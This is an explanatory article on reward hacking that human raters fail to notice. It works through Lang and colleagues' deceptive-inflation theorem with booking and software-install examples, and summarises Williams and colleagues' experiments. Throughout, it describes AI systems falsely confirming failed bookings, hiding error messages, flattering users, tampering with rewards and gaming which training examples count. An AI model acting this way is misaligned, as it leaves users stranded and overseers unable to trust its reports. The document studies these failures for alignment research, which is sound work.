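# Reward Hacking That Human Raters Approve Without Noticing

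## What does it mean for a rater to reward a false report without noticing?

Companies train AI assistants partly on human ratings, which makes highly rated kinds of output more common. A rater is anyone who supplies this feedback, whether a paid annotator, an end user, or a simulated person standing in for one. Reward hacking means scoring well on a training signal in a way its designers did not want. In one kind of reward hacking, the rater approves an outcome they would reject if they knew how it came about.

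*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard example. A user asks a chatbot to book a flight. The chatbot sends a request to a booking tool, a separate program, which returns an error. The error goes into the model's input, but the chat window shows the user only the messages. The chatbot then tells the user, "your flight is booked". The user sees the confirmation and clicks thumbs-up. Later, the company trains the model on the conversation and its positive label, which makes the model more likely to write a similar message after a similar conversation.

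If the chatbot had reported the failure instead, the simulated users in the study would probably have given it negative feedback, as they tended to do when it mentioned an error. So the training data can label a false success report (a statement that a task is complete when the state of the system shows otherwise) as good and an honest report as bad. Williams and colleagues trained a language model on ratings like these, and it learned to claim bookings it had not made.

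The user in this story gave a thumbs-up that was reasonable for the conversation they could read but wrong for the trajectory, which is the full record of the episode, including tool calls and their results. The rater's position is called partial observability because they see only part of the trajectory, or only part of what follows from it.

### From a thumbs-up to a changed model

The usual method for training on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour. The program learned Atari games and simulated robot movement from those choices alone, without access to the game's score. The method was attractive because people can often recognise a good result that they could not write down as a formula. OpenAI's post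 about the same work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that teaching a simulated backflip took about 900 judgements and less than an hour of one person's time.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a three-step pipeline for language models. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict ratings. Finally, they have the language model generate replies, score them with the reward model, and update the language model towards replies that score well.

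Developers use a reward model because people cannot rate every output that training generates. When raters compare pairs of replies, the model gives each reply a score, and developers train it so that a larger gap between two scores predicts that raters will more consistently prefer the higher-scoring reply. When raters click a button, the model can simply estimate the chance of a click. Either way, it learns to predict raters' verdicts, including those that are wrong because the rater missed something. Letting the reward model read the booking tool's error would not by itself help, because it is trained to predict the user's click, which was a thumbs-up.

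Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", which is why developers usually add a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. Some methods don't use a reward model. Williams and colleagues used one such method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains directly on single replies labeled good or bad. This suits thumbs-up data because users rarely rate two answers to the same question.

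Such data appeals to companies because it costs them nothing to collect, tracks the satisfaction that keeps customers, and may help them build assistants that fit individual users better than an annotator's guidelines could. Several companies have described using it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta on the heart emoji that users of the company's chatbot can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages received one, so the team built a training set of one million examples in which 10% had one. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, turns users' responses to its coding model into rewards and releases a new version of the model as often as every five hours.

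Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write $r^{*}$ for what the developers want and $\tilde{r}$ for the score that training uses. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation shifts the model towards outputs that raise $\tilde{r}$ while lowering $r^{*}$. In the booking case, $\tilde{r}$ is the thumbs-up and $r^{*}$ includes having a seat on the plane.

### Why the rater misses it

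Sometimes the rater never sees the evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that ChatGPT users rated answers without seeing the web pages behind them, while OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on those ratings. Similarly, someone might ask an assistant to check a restaurant's website for step-free access, read a confident yes, and give it a thumbs-up without opening the site. The paper also constructs an example in which an assistant installing software redirects the error messages to a location that discards them. The person watching sees no errors and cannot tell whether the installation failed or never began. Here the assistant's own action removed the evidence, whereas in the restaurant example the chat window never showed it.

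In other cases the evidence is on the screen, but checking it takes more time than the rater will spend. Suppose an assistant reconciles a year of household receipts and produces a spreadsheet of 600 rows with a note that everything adds up. The rater could inspect every row, but almost nobody will. Lang and colleagues include a similar case, in which an assistant clutters its output with overly verbose logs, and they expect the problem to grow as assistants take on longer tasks. Lack of expertise has the same effect, since a person who cannot read code judges a program by its summary even with the whole program in front of them.

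A rater may also miss a problem because it hasn't appeared yet. For example, a user gives an assistant a good rating for recommending a cheap phone contract, then discovers the exit fee eleven months later. Williams and colleagues use the term myopia for people's approval of outputs whose bad effects appear only after the rating. Faster training loops leave less time for these effects to appear before feedback is collected. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor's model typically receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Many software bugs take longer than that to surface.

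In the booking case, the error is hidden and the user discovers it late, at the airport if not before. These two causes are still worth separating because they call for different fixes. Displaying the tool's error message would solve the booking case but would not help with the 600-row spreadsheet. Waiting until the departure date to ask for a rating would also work for the booking, but not for an arithmetic slip that no one ever finds.

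### Mistakes, flattery and tampering

An honest mistake can look the same to the user. Suppose the booking tool malfunctions and returns a confirmation for a seat it never reserved. The chatbot passes the confirmation on, and the user approves the false statement. Unlike in the original case, nothing in the trajectory contradicts the chatbot's message. Anyone with the full record can check this without guessing at the model's state of mind. Approving the honest mistake reinforces the sound habit of reporting what the tool returned, while approving the original message reinforces claiming success after an error.

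Flattery is a different problem because the rater sees it and likes it. Lambert defines this behaviour, called sycophancy, as over-agreeing with or flattering users even at the cost of truthfulness. The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which probably strengthened the shift towards agreeable answers, though the company blamed a combination of changes. Users who tried the new version before launch had seemed to like it. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that training a model too hard to earn heart emojis from users led it to sign off with "Bye! Sending Love!", which users could see when they reacted. The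 most aggressive version they tested on live users raised the rate of heart reactions by 28%.

The line between this and flattery is blurry, however. OpenAI's list of what went wrong with GPT-4o includes urging impulsive actions and fuelling anger. Someone may enjoy that encouragement, rate it highly, and regret following it a month later. The harm is delayed, as in the phone contract example.

In reward tampering, a system alters the mechanism that produces the reward. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, note that any objective exists physically somewhere, as a function stored on a computer or as preferences in a person's head, and that an agent acting in the world might change either one. Anthropic researchers found that models which had learned milder forms of gaming sometimes went on to alter their own reward function, while a comparison model without that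 training never tried to in 100,000 trials. The booking case involves no tampering, because the thumbs-up button works and the training code runs as written.

One hack at Cursor fits neither description, because no user believed anything false and the reward code stayed as it was. The company's pipeline used to discard examples with invalid tool calls. Jackson and colleagues found the model making such calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. The model was thus affecting which examples counted, and Cursor stopped the hack by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

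### Selection without intent

Training can lead the booking chatbot to make false reports without any intention to deceive, though Williams and colleagues describe it as lying. In *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt defines deception as misleading the supervisor because doing so earns equal or better reward, and he says this implies nothing about the system's intent.

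The mathematics of RLHF shows why none is necessary. Lambert derives the model that training would reach if the optimisation ran to completion:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of producing reply $y$ in conversation $x$, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for that reply, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose that after a failed booking, the starting model reports the failure 98 times in 100 and writes a false confirmation twice, perhaps only because confirmations usually follow booking requests in its training text. The false confirmation scores 1, the honest report scores 0, and $\beta$ is 0.25. The formula multiplies the odds of the false confirmation by $e^{4}$, or about 55, and its share of replies rises from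 2% to about 53%. The formula has no term for what the model believes or wants, so whether a trained model also represents its report as false is a separate, empirical question.

The calculation does require the false report to score better on average, which depends on how often raters catch it. Steinhardt gives an example on a scale from 1 to 7, where a typical good answer earns 6, an undetected deception 6.5 and a detected one 1. Deception that goes undetected with probability $p$ earns $6.5p + (1-p)$ on average, which exceeds 6 only when $p$ is above roughly 91%. With those payoffs, honesty scores higher on average if raters catch even one deception in ten. The booking user catches none during the conversation. One would expect false reports to be concentrated in cases like this, where the rater cannot check them.

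An early precedent involved no language. In the 2017 experiments, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to grasp objects, guided only by people's choices between video clips. The robot's controller learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators could not tell the difference from the camera's position, and they rewarded the pose. It is hard to say this controller wanted to mislead anyone, since its only input from the evaluators was a signal derived from which clips they preferred.

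Researchers still classify such cases differently. Krakovna and colleagues treat the robot hand as a fault in the human feedback. Wang and colleagues classify "camera-angle hacks", along with rewritten tests and exploits of logging systems, as interference with the channel through which people observe the system. Both descriptions fit, because the hand fooled the evaluators by moving into their line of sight. OpenAI responded by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy for the evaluators to judge.

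## Why does rating by what can be seen favour a false report over an honest one?

When a user gives a thumbs-up to a false "your flight is booked", they are rating the trip they think they have. Lang and colleagues built a mathematical model of this, which can be used to calculate when a false report will score higher than an honest one. They also proved that when training on such ratings produces behaviour worse than the best available, the failure takes at least one of two forms.

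### True return and observed return

In the model, an assistant follows a policy $\pi$, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Running the policy produces a trajectory $\tau$. The true return $G(\tau)$ is how good that trajectory is by the rater's own values, given all the facts. The rater sees only part of the trajectory, $O(\tau)$, which in the booking case is the chat window.

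The rater does know that some things happen out of sight. On reading "your flight is booked", they consider the trajectories that could have led to this message, including some in which the tool failed. Lang and colleagues write $B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))$ for the probability that the rater assigns to trajectory $\tau'$ after seeing $O(\tau)$. The observed return is the average of the true return under that belief:

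$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))\, G(\tau')$$

Two trajectories that look the same to the rater have the same observed return, even if the agent booked the flight in only one of them.

A policy can produce many trajectories, so we compare policies by their average returns. $J(\pi)$ is the average true return over the trajectories that $\pi$ produces, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ is the average observed return.

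Developers want a policy with a high $J$. Lang and colleagues show that RLHF pushes towards a high $J_{\text{obs}}$ instead. In their model raters compare pairs of trajectories, and they prefer $\tau$ to $\tau'$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(k\,[G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) - G_{\text{obs}}(\tau')]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $k$ measures how consistently the rater picks whichever option seems better. If one trajectory seems 8 points better than another and $k$ is 0.25, the rater prefers it about 88% of the time. Given enough comparisons, a training algorithm can estimate that percentage and work backwards to the gap of 8. The standard algorithm then treats 8 as the gap in true return, because it has no variable for anything the rater failed to see. The reward model therefore converges on $G_{\text{obs}}$, plus a constant that does not affect which policy comes out on top.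 The same holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

In a post about the paper, Lang and colleagues rewrite the two averages so that they differ in a single factor. Let $P_\pi(\tau)$ be the probability that the policy produces $\tau$, and let $B_\pi(\tau)$ be the probability that the rater assigns to $\tau$, averaged over everything the policy does. Then

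$$J(\pi) = \sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau), \qquad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \sum_\tau B_\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau)$$

A policy scores well on $J$ by producing good trajectories, and on $J_{\text{obs}}$ by making the rater believe it produced them. Often the easiest way to convince someone that their flight is booked is to book it, but after the booking tool returns an error, the easiest way is to falsely tell them that it is booked.

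### A booking example with numbers

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose bookings succeed 70% of the time. A real booking is worth 10 to the user. A failure that the assistant admits is worth −1, for the inconvenience. A failure that the assistant reports as a booking is worth −20, because the user makes plans around a flight they are not on.

The user thinks a "booked" message is true with probability $q$, so they value it at $10q - 20(1-q)$, or $30q - 20$. They have no such uncertainty about an admitted failure, so they value it correctly at −1.

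At $q = 0.9$, a "booked" message seems to be worth 7. An honest assistant says "booked" in 70% of conversations and admits failure in the rest, while another assistant says "booked" every time.

| Policy | Average observed return ($J_{\text{obs}}$) | Average true return ($J$) |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × (−1) = 4.6 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−1) = 6.7 |
| Always say "booked" | 7 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1 |

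Always claiming success raises the average rating by 2.4 and costs the user 5.7.

The two assistants behave differently only after a failed booking, so their ranking depends on whether "booked" seems better to the user than an admission. It does when $30q - 20 > -1$, or when $q$ exceeds 19/30, about 63%. Even a user who isn't gullible can prefer the false report. Suppose they have learned that the assistant always claims success and that 30% of its claims are false. Their $q$ is then 0.7, which is correct for this assistant. "Booked" now seems worth only 1, but an admission still seems worth −1, so always claiming success averages 1 and honesty averages 0.4. Because the user can't tell true claims from false ones, their doubt lowers the score of both equally, and a false claim still scores higher than an admission.

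Higher stakes reduce the advantage of a false report. If a false "booked" were worth −100 to the user, it would outscore an admission only when $q$ exceeded 90%. False reports are therefore likely to have the largest advantage on errands where the user trusts the assistant and thinks little is at risk.

### Deceptive inflation, overjustification and the theorem

Lang and colleagues measure how far the rater misjudges each trajectory:

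$$E^{+}(\tau) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) - G(\tau)), \qquad E^{-}(\tau) = \max(0,\; G(\tau) - G_{\text{obs}}(\tau))$$

$E^{+}$ is the overestimation error and $E^{-}$ is the underestimation error. At $q = 0.9$, a real booking is worth 10 but seems to be worth 7, so the user underestimates it by 3. A false claim is worth −20 but also seems to be worth 7, so the user overestimates it by 27. Averaged over all its conversations, the assistant that always claims success has an overestimation error $\bar{E}^{+}$ of 0.3 × 27 = 8.1 and an underestimation error $\bar{E}^{-}$ of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. The honest assistant has an overestimation error of 0 and the same underestimation error of 2.1.

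A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if it has a higher $\bar{E}^{+}$, meaning the rater overestimates it more, and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$, meaning it gets better ratings. The assistant that always says "booked" meets this definition compared with the honest one. Like Steinhardt's definition of deception, this one does not require intent.

A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower $\bar{E}^{-}$ and a lower $J$, meaning that it reduces the rater's undue pessimism but also reduces the true return. In the paper's example, a PhD student meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain the week's work in fifteen minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning what to do next, but instead goes through the work in detail for the full hour. The advisor learns more about the past week, but the student leaves without a plan. In their post, the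 same researchers compare overjustification to a child vacuuming whichever room their parents are in. The parents see more of the cleaning, but no more of it gets done, and they have to listen to the noise wherever they go.

The main result, Theorem 4.5, applies when observations are deterministic, meaning that a given trajectory always looks the same to the rater. Let $\pi_{\text{true}}$ be a policy that maximizes $J$, and let $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ be one that maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$, which is what RLHF would select with unlimited data. If $\pi_{\text{true}}$ does not also maximize $J_{\text{obs}}$, and $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ does not also maximize $J$, then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi_{\text{true}}$.

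The proof is short. For any single trajectory, at least one of the two errors is zero and the other is the size of the rater's mistake, so $G_{\text{obs}} - G = E^{+} - E^{-}$. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi)$$

In the booking example, this gives 7 − 1 = 8.1 − 2.1 for the assistant that always claims success and 4.6 − 6.7 = 0 − 2.1 for the honest one.

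Now compare $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ with $\pi_{\text{true}}$. By assumption $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher for $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ and $J$ is lower, so the left side of the equation is larger. The right side must be larger too, which is possible only if $\bar{E}^{+}$ is higher or $\bar{E}^{-}$ is lower. A higher $\bar{E}^{+}$ together with the higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation. A lower $\bar{E}^{-}$ together with the lower $J$ is overjustification. (The paper's appendix has the inequality for $J$ the wrong way round in its last step, evidently a misprint.)

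Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the theorem quantitatively. They call $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ the evaluation error. Moving from $\pi_{\text{true}}$ to $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must raise this error by at least as much as it lowers the true return. In the booking example, the evaluation error rises by 8.1, from −2.1 to 6, while the true return falls by 5.7.

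The proof uses the word "highest" only to establish that the average rating went up and the average true value went down, so the same reasoning applies to any two policies, such as one model before and after a round of training. If the model's ratings rose and its true value fell, raters must now overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. The theorem does not predict how often this happens or which of the two errors will change.

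For tasks with right and wrong answers, an experimenter who has the correct answers can count these errors. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and that raters are always sure of their verdict. Then $\bar{E}^{+}$ is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and $\bar{E}^{-}$ is the share that are right but rejected. If training raises approval without raising the share of right answers, raters must be accepting more wrong answers or rejecting fewer right ones.

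Overestimation alone does not show that training has failed, because a rater can overestimate the best policy and underestimate a poor one. The paper gives small examples of both. In one, training rejects the best action only because the rater cannot distinguish it from a disastrous one, and instead selects a mediocre action that the rater somewhat underestimates. Both definitions therefore compare a policy with a reference rather than looking only at the size of the error.

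### Paying for proof

The booking example shows overjustification if the assistant has one more option. After a real booking, it can attach proof that it cannot fake, such as the airline's own record of the reservation. Going through the proof takes the user time and effort, which lowers the booking's value by 2, so a proven booking is worth 8 and also seems to be worth 8. By the user's own values, the best policy is still to report honestly without proof, which is worth 6.7.

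Suppose the user is sceptical, with $q = 0.5$. An unproven "booked" message seems worth −5, so the assistant gets better ratings by proving every real booking and admitting every failure. Both averages are then 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × (−1) = 5.3. Nobody is deceived, and the user's underestimation error falls from 10.5 to 0, but the user is 1.4 worse off than if they had accepted an honest assistant's word without proof.

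With a trusting user ($q = 0.9$), a proven booking (8) still seems better than an unproven one (7), and a false claim (7) still seems better than an admission (−1). The best-rated assistant therefore proves its real bookings and lies about the failed ones. Its $J_{\text{obs}}$ is 7.7, but its $J$ is −0.4, so it is worse for the user than an assistant that always says "booked" and never proves anything. It shows both deceptive inflation and overjustification.

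| User's trust in an unproven "booked" ($q$) | Best-rated behaviour after a real booking | Best-rated behaviour after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 63% | Send proof | Admit it |
| 63% to 93% | Send proof | Say "booked" |
| Above 93% | Say "booked" without proof | Say "booked" |

A real user would probably notice the pattern in the middle row. If every genuine booking arrives with proof, a claim without proof must be false, and $q$ should drop to zero. The model leaves this out because it keeps the rater's belief fixed while the policy changes.

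### A rater whose belief keeps up

In an appendix, Lang and colleagues drop that restriction. They assume that the rater knows the exact policy and how the environment responds to each action, and draws the correct probabilistic conclusion from what they see. Under those conditions $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$ for every policy, so training on ratings also optimizes $J$, as developers hoped.

In the booking example without proof, this rater uses a different $q$ for each assistant. They know that the honest assistant's claims are always true, so they value its "booked" messages at the full 10, and its average is 6.7. The same message from the assistant that always claims success is true 70% of the time, so they value it at 1, and the honest assistant comes out ahead by the correct margin.

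The user still misjudges individual conversations with the dishonest assistant, underestimating each real booking by 9 and overestimating each false one by 21. But 70% of the bookings are real and 30% are false, so each kind of error shifts the average by 6.3 in opposite directions, and the two cancel out. The errors cancel for any policy because correct beliefs, averaged over everything the policy does, match how often each trajectory occurs.

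Lang and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic and point out that such a rater could give correct feedback without observing anything. Someone who knows a policy that well can calculate its expected return, so developers with that knowledge would hardly need ratings.

The correction is also hard to apply in practice, because the same words in the same chat must score high when one assistant writes them and low when another does. A reward model trained on raters' verdicts on conversations gives a conversation the same score whichever assistant wrote it. The assistant also keeps changing during training, and the ratings reflect what people believed about earlier versions.

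It is more plausible that the user's belief catches up later, but in the booking example this probably would not solve the problem. With a 70% success rate, the user's trust can fall no lower than 0.7, even after they have fully adjusted to an assistant that always claims success, and 0.7 is still above the threshold of 63%. If the tool worked only half the time, trust would fall to 0.5, and false claims would be rated lower than honest reports. The assistant would then become more honest, trust would recover, and false claims would be rated higher again. The balance point is where trust, $q$, is exactly 19/30, which happens when the assistant lies about 58% of its failures.

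Developers could instead try to correct for a fixed belief that they know, though even a perfect correction can leave the rater's values ambiguous.

### Hidden error messages

Lang and colleagues put numbers on their example of the assistant that hides error messages from a rater who reads its log. The assistant has to install drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on the card. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10, while a failed attempt at CUDA loses 5. A normal CUDA installation logs success or failure, whereas one with errors hidden logs only success. A hidden failure carries a further penalty $r$ because the rater dislikes it more than an open one.

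If the log shows that the drivers were installed and then nothing, the rater has two explanations. Perhaps the assistant stopped there, which is worth 1. Or perhaps it tried CUDA, failed and hid the error, which is worth $-4 - r$. The rater gives the second explanation probability $p_{\text{hide}}$, so the silent log seems to be worth $1 - p_{\text{hide}}(5 + r)$. An openly logged failure is worth −4. Hiding the error therefore gets the better rating whenever

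$$p_{\text{hide}} < \frac{5}{5 + r}$$

With a penalty of 1, a rater stops rewarding concealment only when they are more than about 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure. A rater who is 80% sure will still reward concealment, because a visible failure looks worse to them than a silent log they suspect.

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, the penalty is 1 and $p_{\text{hide}}$ is 0.5. Installing it openly has an average true return of 3.5, which is also what the rater sees. Installing it with errors hidden has a true return of only 3, but the return appears to the rater to be 4.5. The assistant achieves this deceptive inflation without stating anything false.

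If CUDA has less than a one-in-three chance of installing, the best policy is to stop after installing the drivers. But RLHF will not select that policy if the installation has any chance of success, whatever the rater believes. Stopping always leaves a suspicious log that shows neither an error nor a success. Trying with errors hidden leaves the same log when the installation fails and a visible success when it works, so it always seems at least as good and sometimes much better.

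Raising the rater's suspicion above the threshold does not fix this. Training then favours openly attempting an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure shows that the assistant was not hiding one. With a 10% chance of success, the attempt has a true return of −2.5, compared with 1 for stopping. Lang and colleagues classify this behaviour as overjustification.

In the second example, the assistant's task is to install Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the NumPy installer logs only errors, so silence can mean success here, but it can also mean that NumPy was never installed. The assistant can switch on detailed logging, which proves success but fills the log with text the rater would prefer not to read. Let $p_{\text{default}}$ be the rater's confidence that silence means NumPy is there. With a 50% chance of success and a penalty of 1 for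 the long log, training favours detailed logging when $p_{\text{default}}$ is below 0.3, which is overjustification. Above 0.3, training favours skipping NumPy, because an attempt might fail visibly, whereas doing nothing leaves a clean log that the rater takes for success. At $p_{\text{default}} = 0.9$, the rater overestimates the assistant that skips NumPy by 4.5 points on average.

This is the closest of the paper's examples to a false success report. Skipping the installation counts as deceptive inflation and, oddly, also as overjustification, even though the assistant has done no work. It meets the definition of overjustification because the true return has fallen and the rater no longer underestimates quiet successes, since there are none.

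Lang and colleagues checked the thresholds by simulation. They gave a learning algorithm a simulated rater's choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of trajectories and had it fit a reward for each state. They then computed the best policy for those rewards, and repeated the process with different values of the penalty and the rater's belief. In the CUDA example, the learned behaviour switched from hiding errors to open installation exactly at the threshold the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, it matched the prediction in all but four cases, where the policy used detailed logging instead of the predicted skipping.

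The agreement checks the derivation, but it is not evidence about how suspicious real people are of a silent log, because the simulated rater followed the model's assumptions exactly. The simulation did test one point that the proof leaves open. Its reward function adds up separate scores for individual states, but a rater's impression of a whole trajectory does not necessarily break down into such a sum. Lang and colleagues set this problem aside for convenience in their post and expect that it does not change the basic picture. The simulation mostly supports this expectation, at least in an environment this small.

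### Which assumptions matter

The formula for the rater's choices, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that the rater calculates an expected value and then chooses with a little noise. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people do not do this. They argue that the assumption is optimistic, and that real raters would create problems at least as bad. In the comments under their post, they agree that the assumption is needed only so that the algorithm can infer scores from preferences. The problem would remain if raters simply wrote down the observed return.

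In the booking example, suppose that "booked" messages get an average score of $b$ and "failed" messages get $f$, however the rater arrives at them, and that the assistant can skip the booking and report a failure. Trying and reporting honestly scores $0.7b + 0.3f$ on average. If $b$ is higher than $f$, always saying "booked" scores more. If $f$ is higher, never trying and reporting a failure scores more. If they are equal, all three strategies score the same. No way of rating the messages alone can therefore make honest work score higher than both alternatives, so training raters to be more careful would not help. Lang and colleagues make the same argument in abstract form, with three actions, two of which look alike.

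The theorem needs observations to be deterministic only for the step showing that RLHF learns $G_{\text{obs}}$. If the log sometimes lost lines at random, the equation linking $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ to the two errors would still hold, but the rater's preferences would be an average over several possible logs. Working backwards from an averaged preference does not give the average gap in observed return, so RLHF would learn something other than $G_{\text{obs}}$, and the theorem would no longer describe its result exactly. The condition is reasonable for a chat window, which displays every message as the assistant wrote it.

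A third assumption in the original model is that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the environment, not on the assistant's actions. Lang and colleagues explicitly exclude the case of an AI system that manages someone's savings and assures them that the savings are growing. A "booked" message is the same kind of assurance. To apply the theorem to it, we have to count the chat transcript as part of the state, alongside the airline's records. Sending a message then changes the state, and the user observes the part of the state that contains the transcript. The mathematics stays the same. Li and colleagues don't need this step because they let observations depend on the whole trajectory, including actions.

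The belief $B$ is harder to defend as a description of people. It assigns a probability to every complete sequence of events that could lie behind what the rater sees, and people don't do this when they read a chat window. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces $B$ with beliefs about features, which are properties a person would care about, such as whether they have a seat. True return adds up how strongly each feature is present, weighted by how much the person values it. Observed return uses the same weights but adds up how strongly the person believes each feature is present. The booking example needs only one such belief, $q$, so its arithmetic stays the same.

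The newer version also covers raters who see everything and still get it wrong. Lang and Forré give the example of a rater who has a complete mathematical proof but lacks the competence to check it. The 600-row spreadsheet is a similar case. The original model covers only missing observations, and applying it to raters who lack time or expertise is an analogy unless the model is extended to include beliefs about features.

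A further objection comes from *RLHS* (2025), a paper on how people mispredict the results of an AI system's advice. It criticises Lang and colleagues for confining the user's welfare to the interaction itself and ignoring what the user later does because of it. This is a fair criticism of their examples, in which everything of value happens inside the terminal, but it is less persuasive against their model. The model requires only that an episode end at some point, so one can extend the episode to the departure date, with the user seeing nothing new until after they have rated the chat. The −20 for a false booking already includes what happens at the airport. However, the model does not explain how users form their expectations of what will happen there, or how far from the truth those expectations tend to be.

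## What does a model learn from users' thumbs-up when they cannot see the failure?

Lang and colleagues' model shows when a false report will earn a better rating than an honest one. It does not show whether an assistant would learn to write the false report during training, since raters can reward only the messages it writes. In 2024, Williams and colleagues tested this on small language models that already had safety training. Within a few rounds of training on simulated users' ratings, the models learned to hide failed bookings.

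### The training loop

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. In each round, the chatbot holds a batch of new conversations with simulated users, and a second language model rates each of the chatbot's messages from 1 to 10 on the user's behalf. The researchers label the top sixteenth of conversations good and the bottom sixteenth bad. They then train the chatbot with KTO, which makes the messages in the good conversations more likely and those in the bad ones less likely. They repeat the process with the updated chatbot until the scores stop rising.

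The labels stand in for thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Real users rarely click, and language models were very bad at imitating this, so the researchers ranked the scores instead. A good label therefore means that a conversation scored higher than others in its batch. Suppose the chatbot holds 160 conversations, the number that most runs sampled per environment, and hides the error in four of them. If those four get the highest scores, they make up four of the ten conversations labelled good, but only one in forty of the whole batch. The next version of the chatbot will hide errors more often, which will produce more such conversations for the rater to label good.

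This may explain how a chatbot that started out almost entirely well behaved changed so quickly. To find high scores, the method relies on the chatbot occasionally writing something different by chance. In early runs, Williams and colleagues used a simpler method that trains only on the best conversations. It gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably, and they attribute the outcome to the ratings rather than the training algorithm.

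They built four settings, for which another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations.

| Setting | What the user brings | What earns a high rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A harmful habit, such as gambling, and a wish to continue | Approval of the habit | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Action advice | Doubt about trying something harmful, such as smoking | A user who tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
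| Political questions | A question that reveals their politics | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |
| Booking assistance | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event | A reply that mentions no error | To hide the error |

Booking assistance is the only setting that depends on something the chat window does not show. In the first and third settings, the user can see everything that matters and likes it anyway.

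### A booking tool that always fails

Each booking conversation begins partway through. In one example, a user wants to surprise their parents with tickets to the musical *Hamilton*. The chatbot asks for the date and the theatre, and the user replies that they need three seats on 5 August. The chatbot sends a search request, and the tool returns an error because it cannot connect to its database. The chatbot then has to write the next message without knowing whether the show has any seats left or whether the user has three of them.

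The chatbot's written instructions make a great user experience its main goal and allow it to pass on ticket details only if they come from a successful tool call. They also state that users cannot see error messages, so a user won't know about an error unless the chatbot mentions it. A chatbot that confirms a booking after an error therefore breaks the rule about ticket details, but it has been told that the user won't notice.

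Other copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct play the user's side. One writes the user's reply, and the chatbot then takes a second turn. Another predicts whether the user will leave, with staying as the default. The rater is instructed to take the user's perspective, mark down long and repetitive replies, and remember that "the user doesn't like errors."

That last instruction gave the rater a reason to mark down any message that admitted a failure, even though nobody had told it to reward lies.

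### Three ways to hide a failure

Williams and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and score how much the chatbot mentioned the error, pretended that the tool had worked, or did something else. As training went on, the chatbot stopped acknowledging errors and sent three other kinds of message instead.

The first was the false success report, a confirmation of a booking that had failed.

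In the second, the chatbot talked the user out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. A user who gives up the trip knows they have no booking, but thinks it is because they changed their mind, when in fact the tool had failed.

In the third, the chatbot carried on as if it had never called the tool, for example by asking for more details. It can do this without saying anything false. The user keeps answering questions without learning that something has gone wrong.

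In the previous section's booking example, the assistant could only admit a failure or claim success. A language model can give other replies, and two of the three behaviours here fall between those options. All three avoid the low rating for an admission, but they harm the user to different degrees. Someone who believes a false confirmation may end up at an airport without a seat. Someone who keeps answering questions loses a few minutes and will probably soon notice that they still have no ticket. The false confirmation is the clearest case of what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation.

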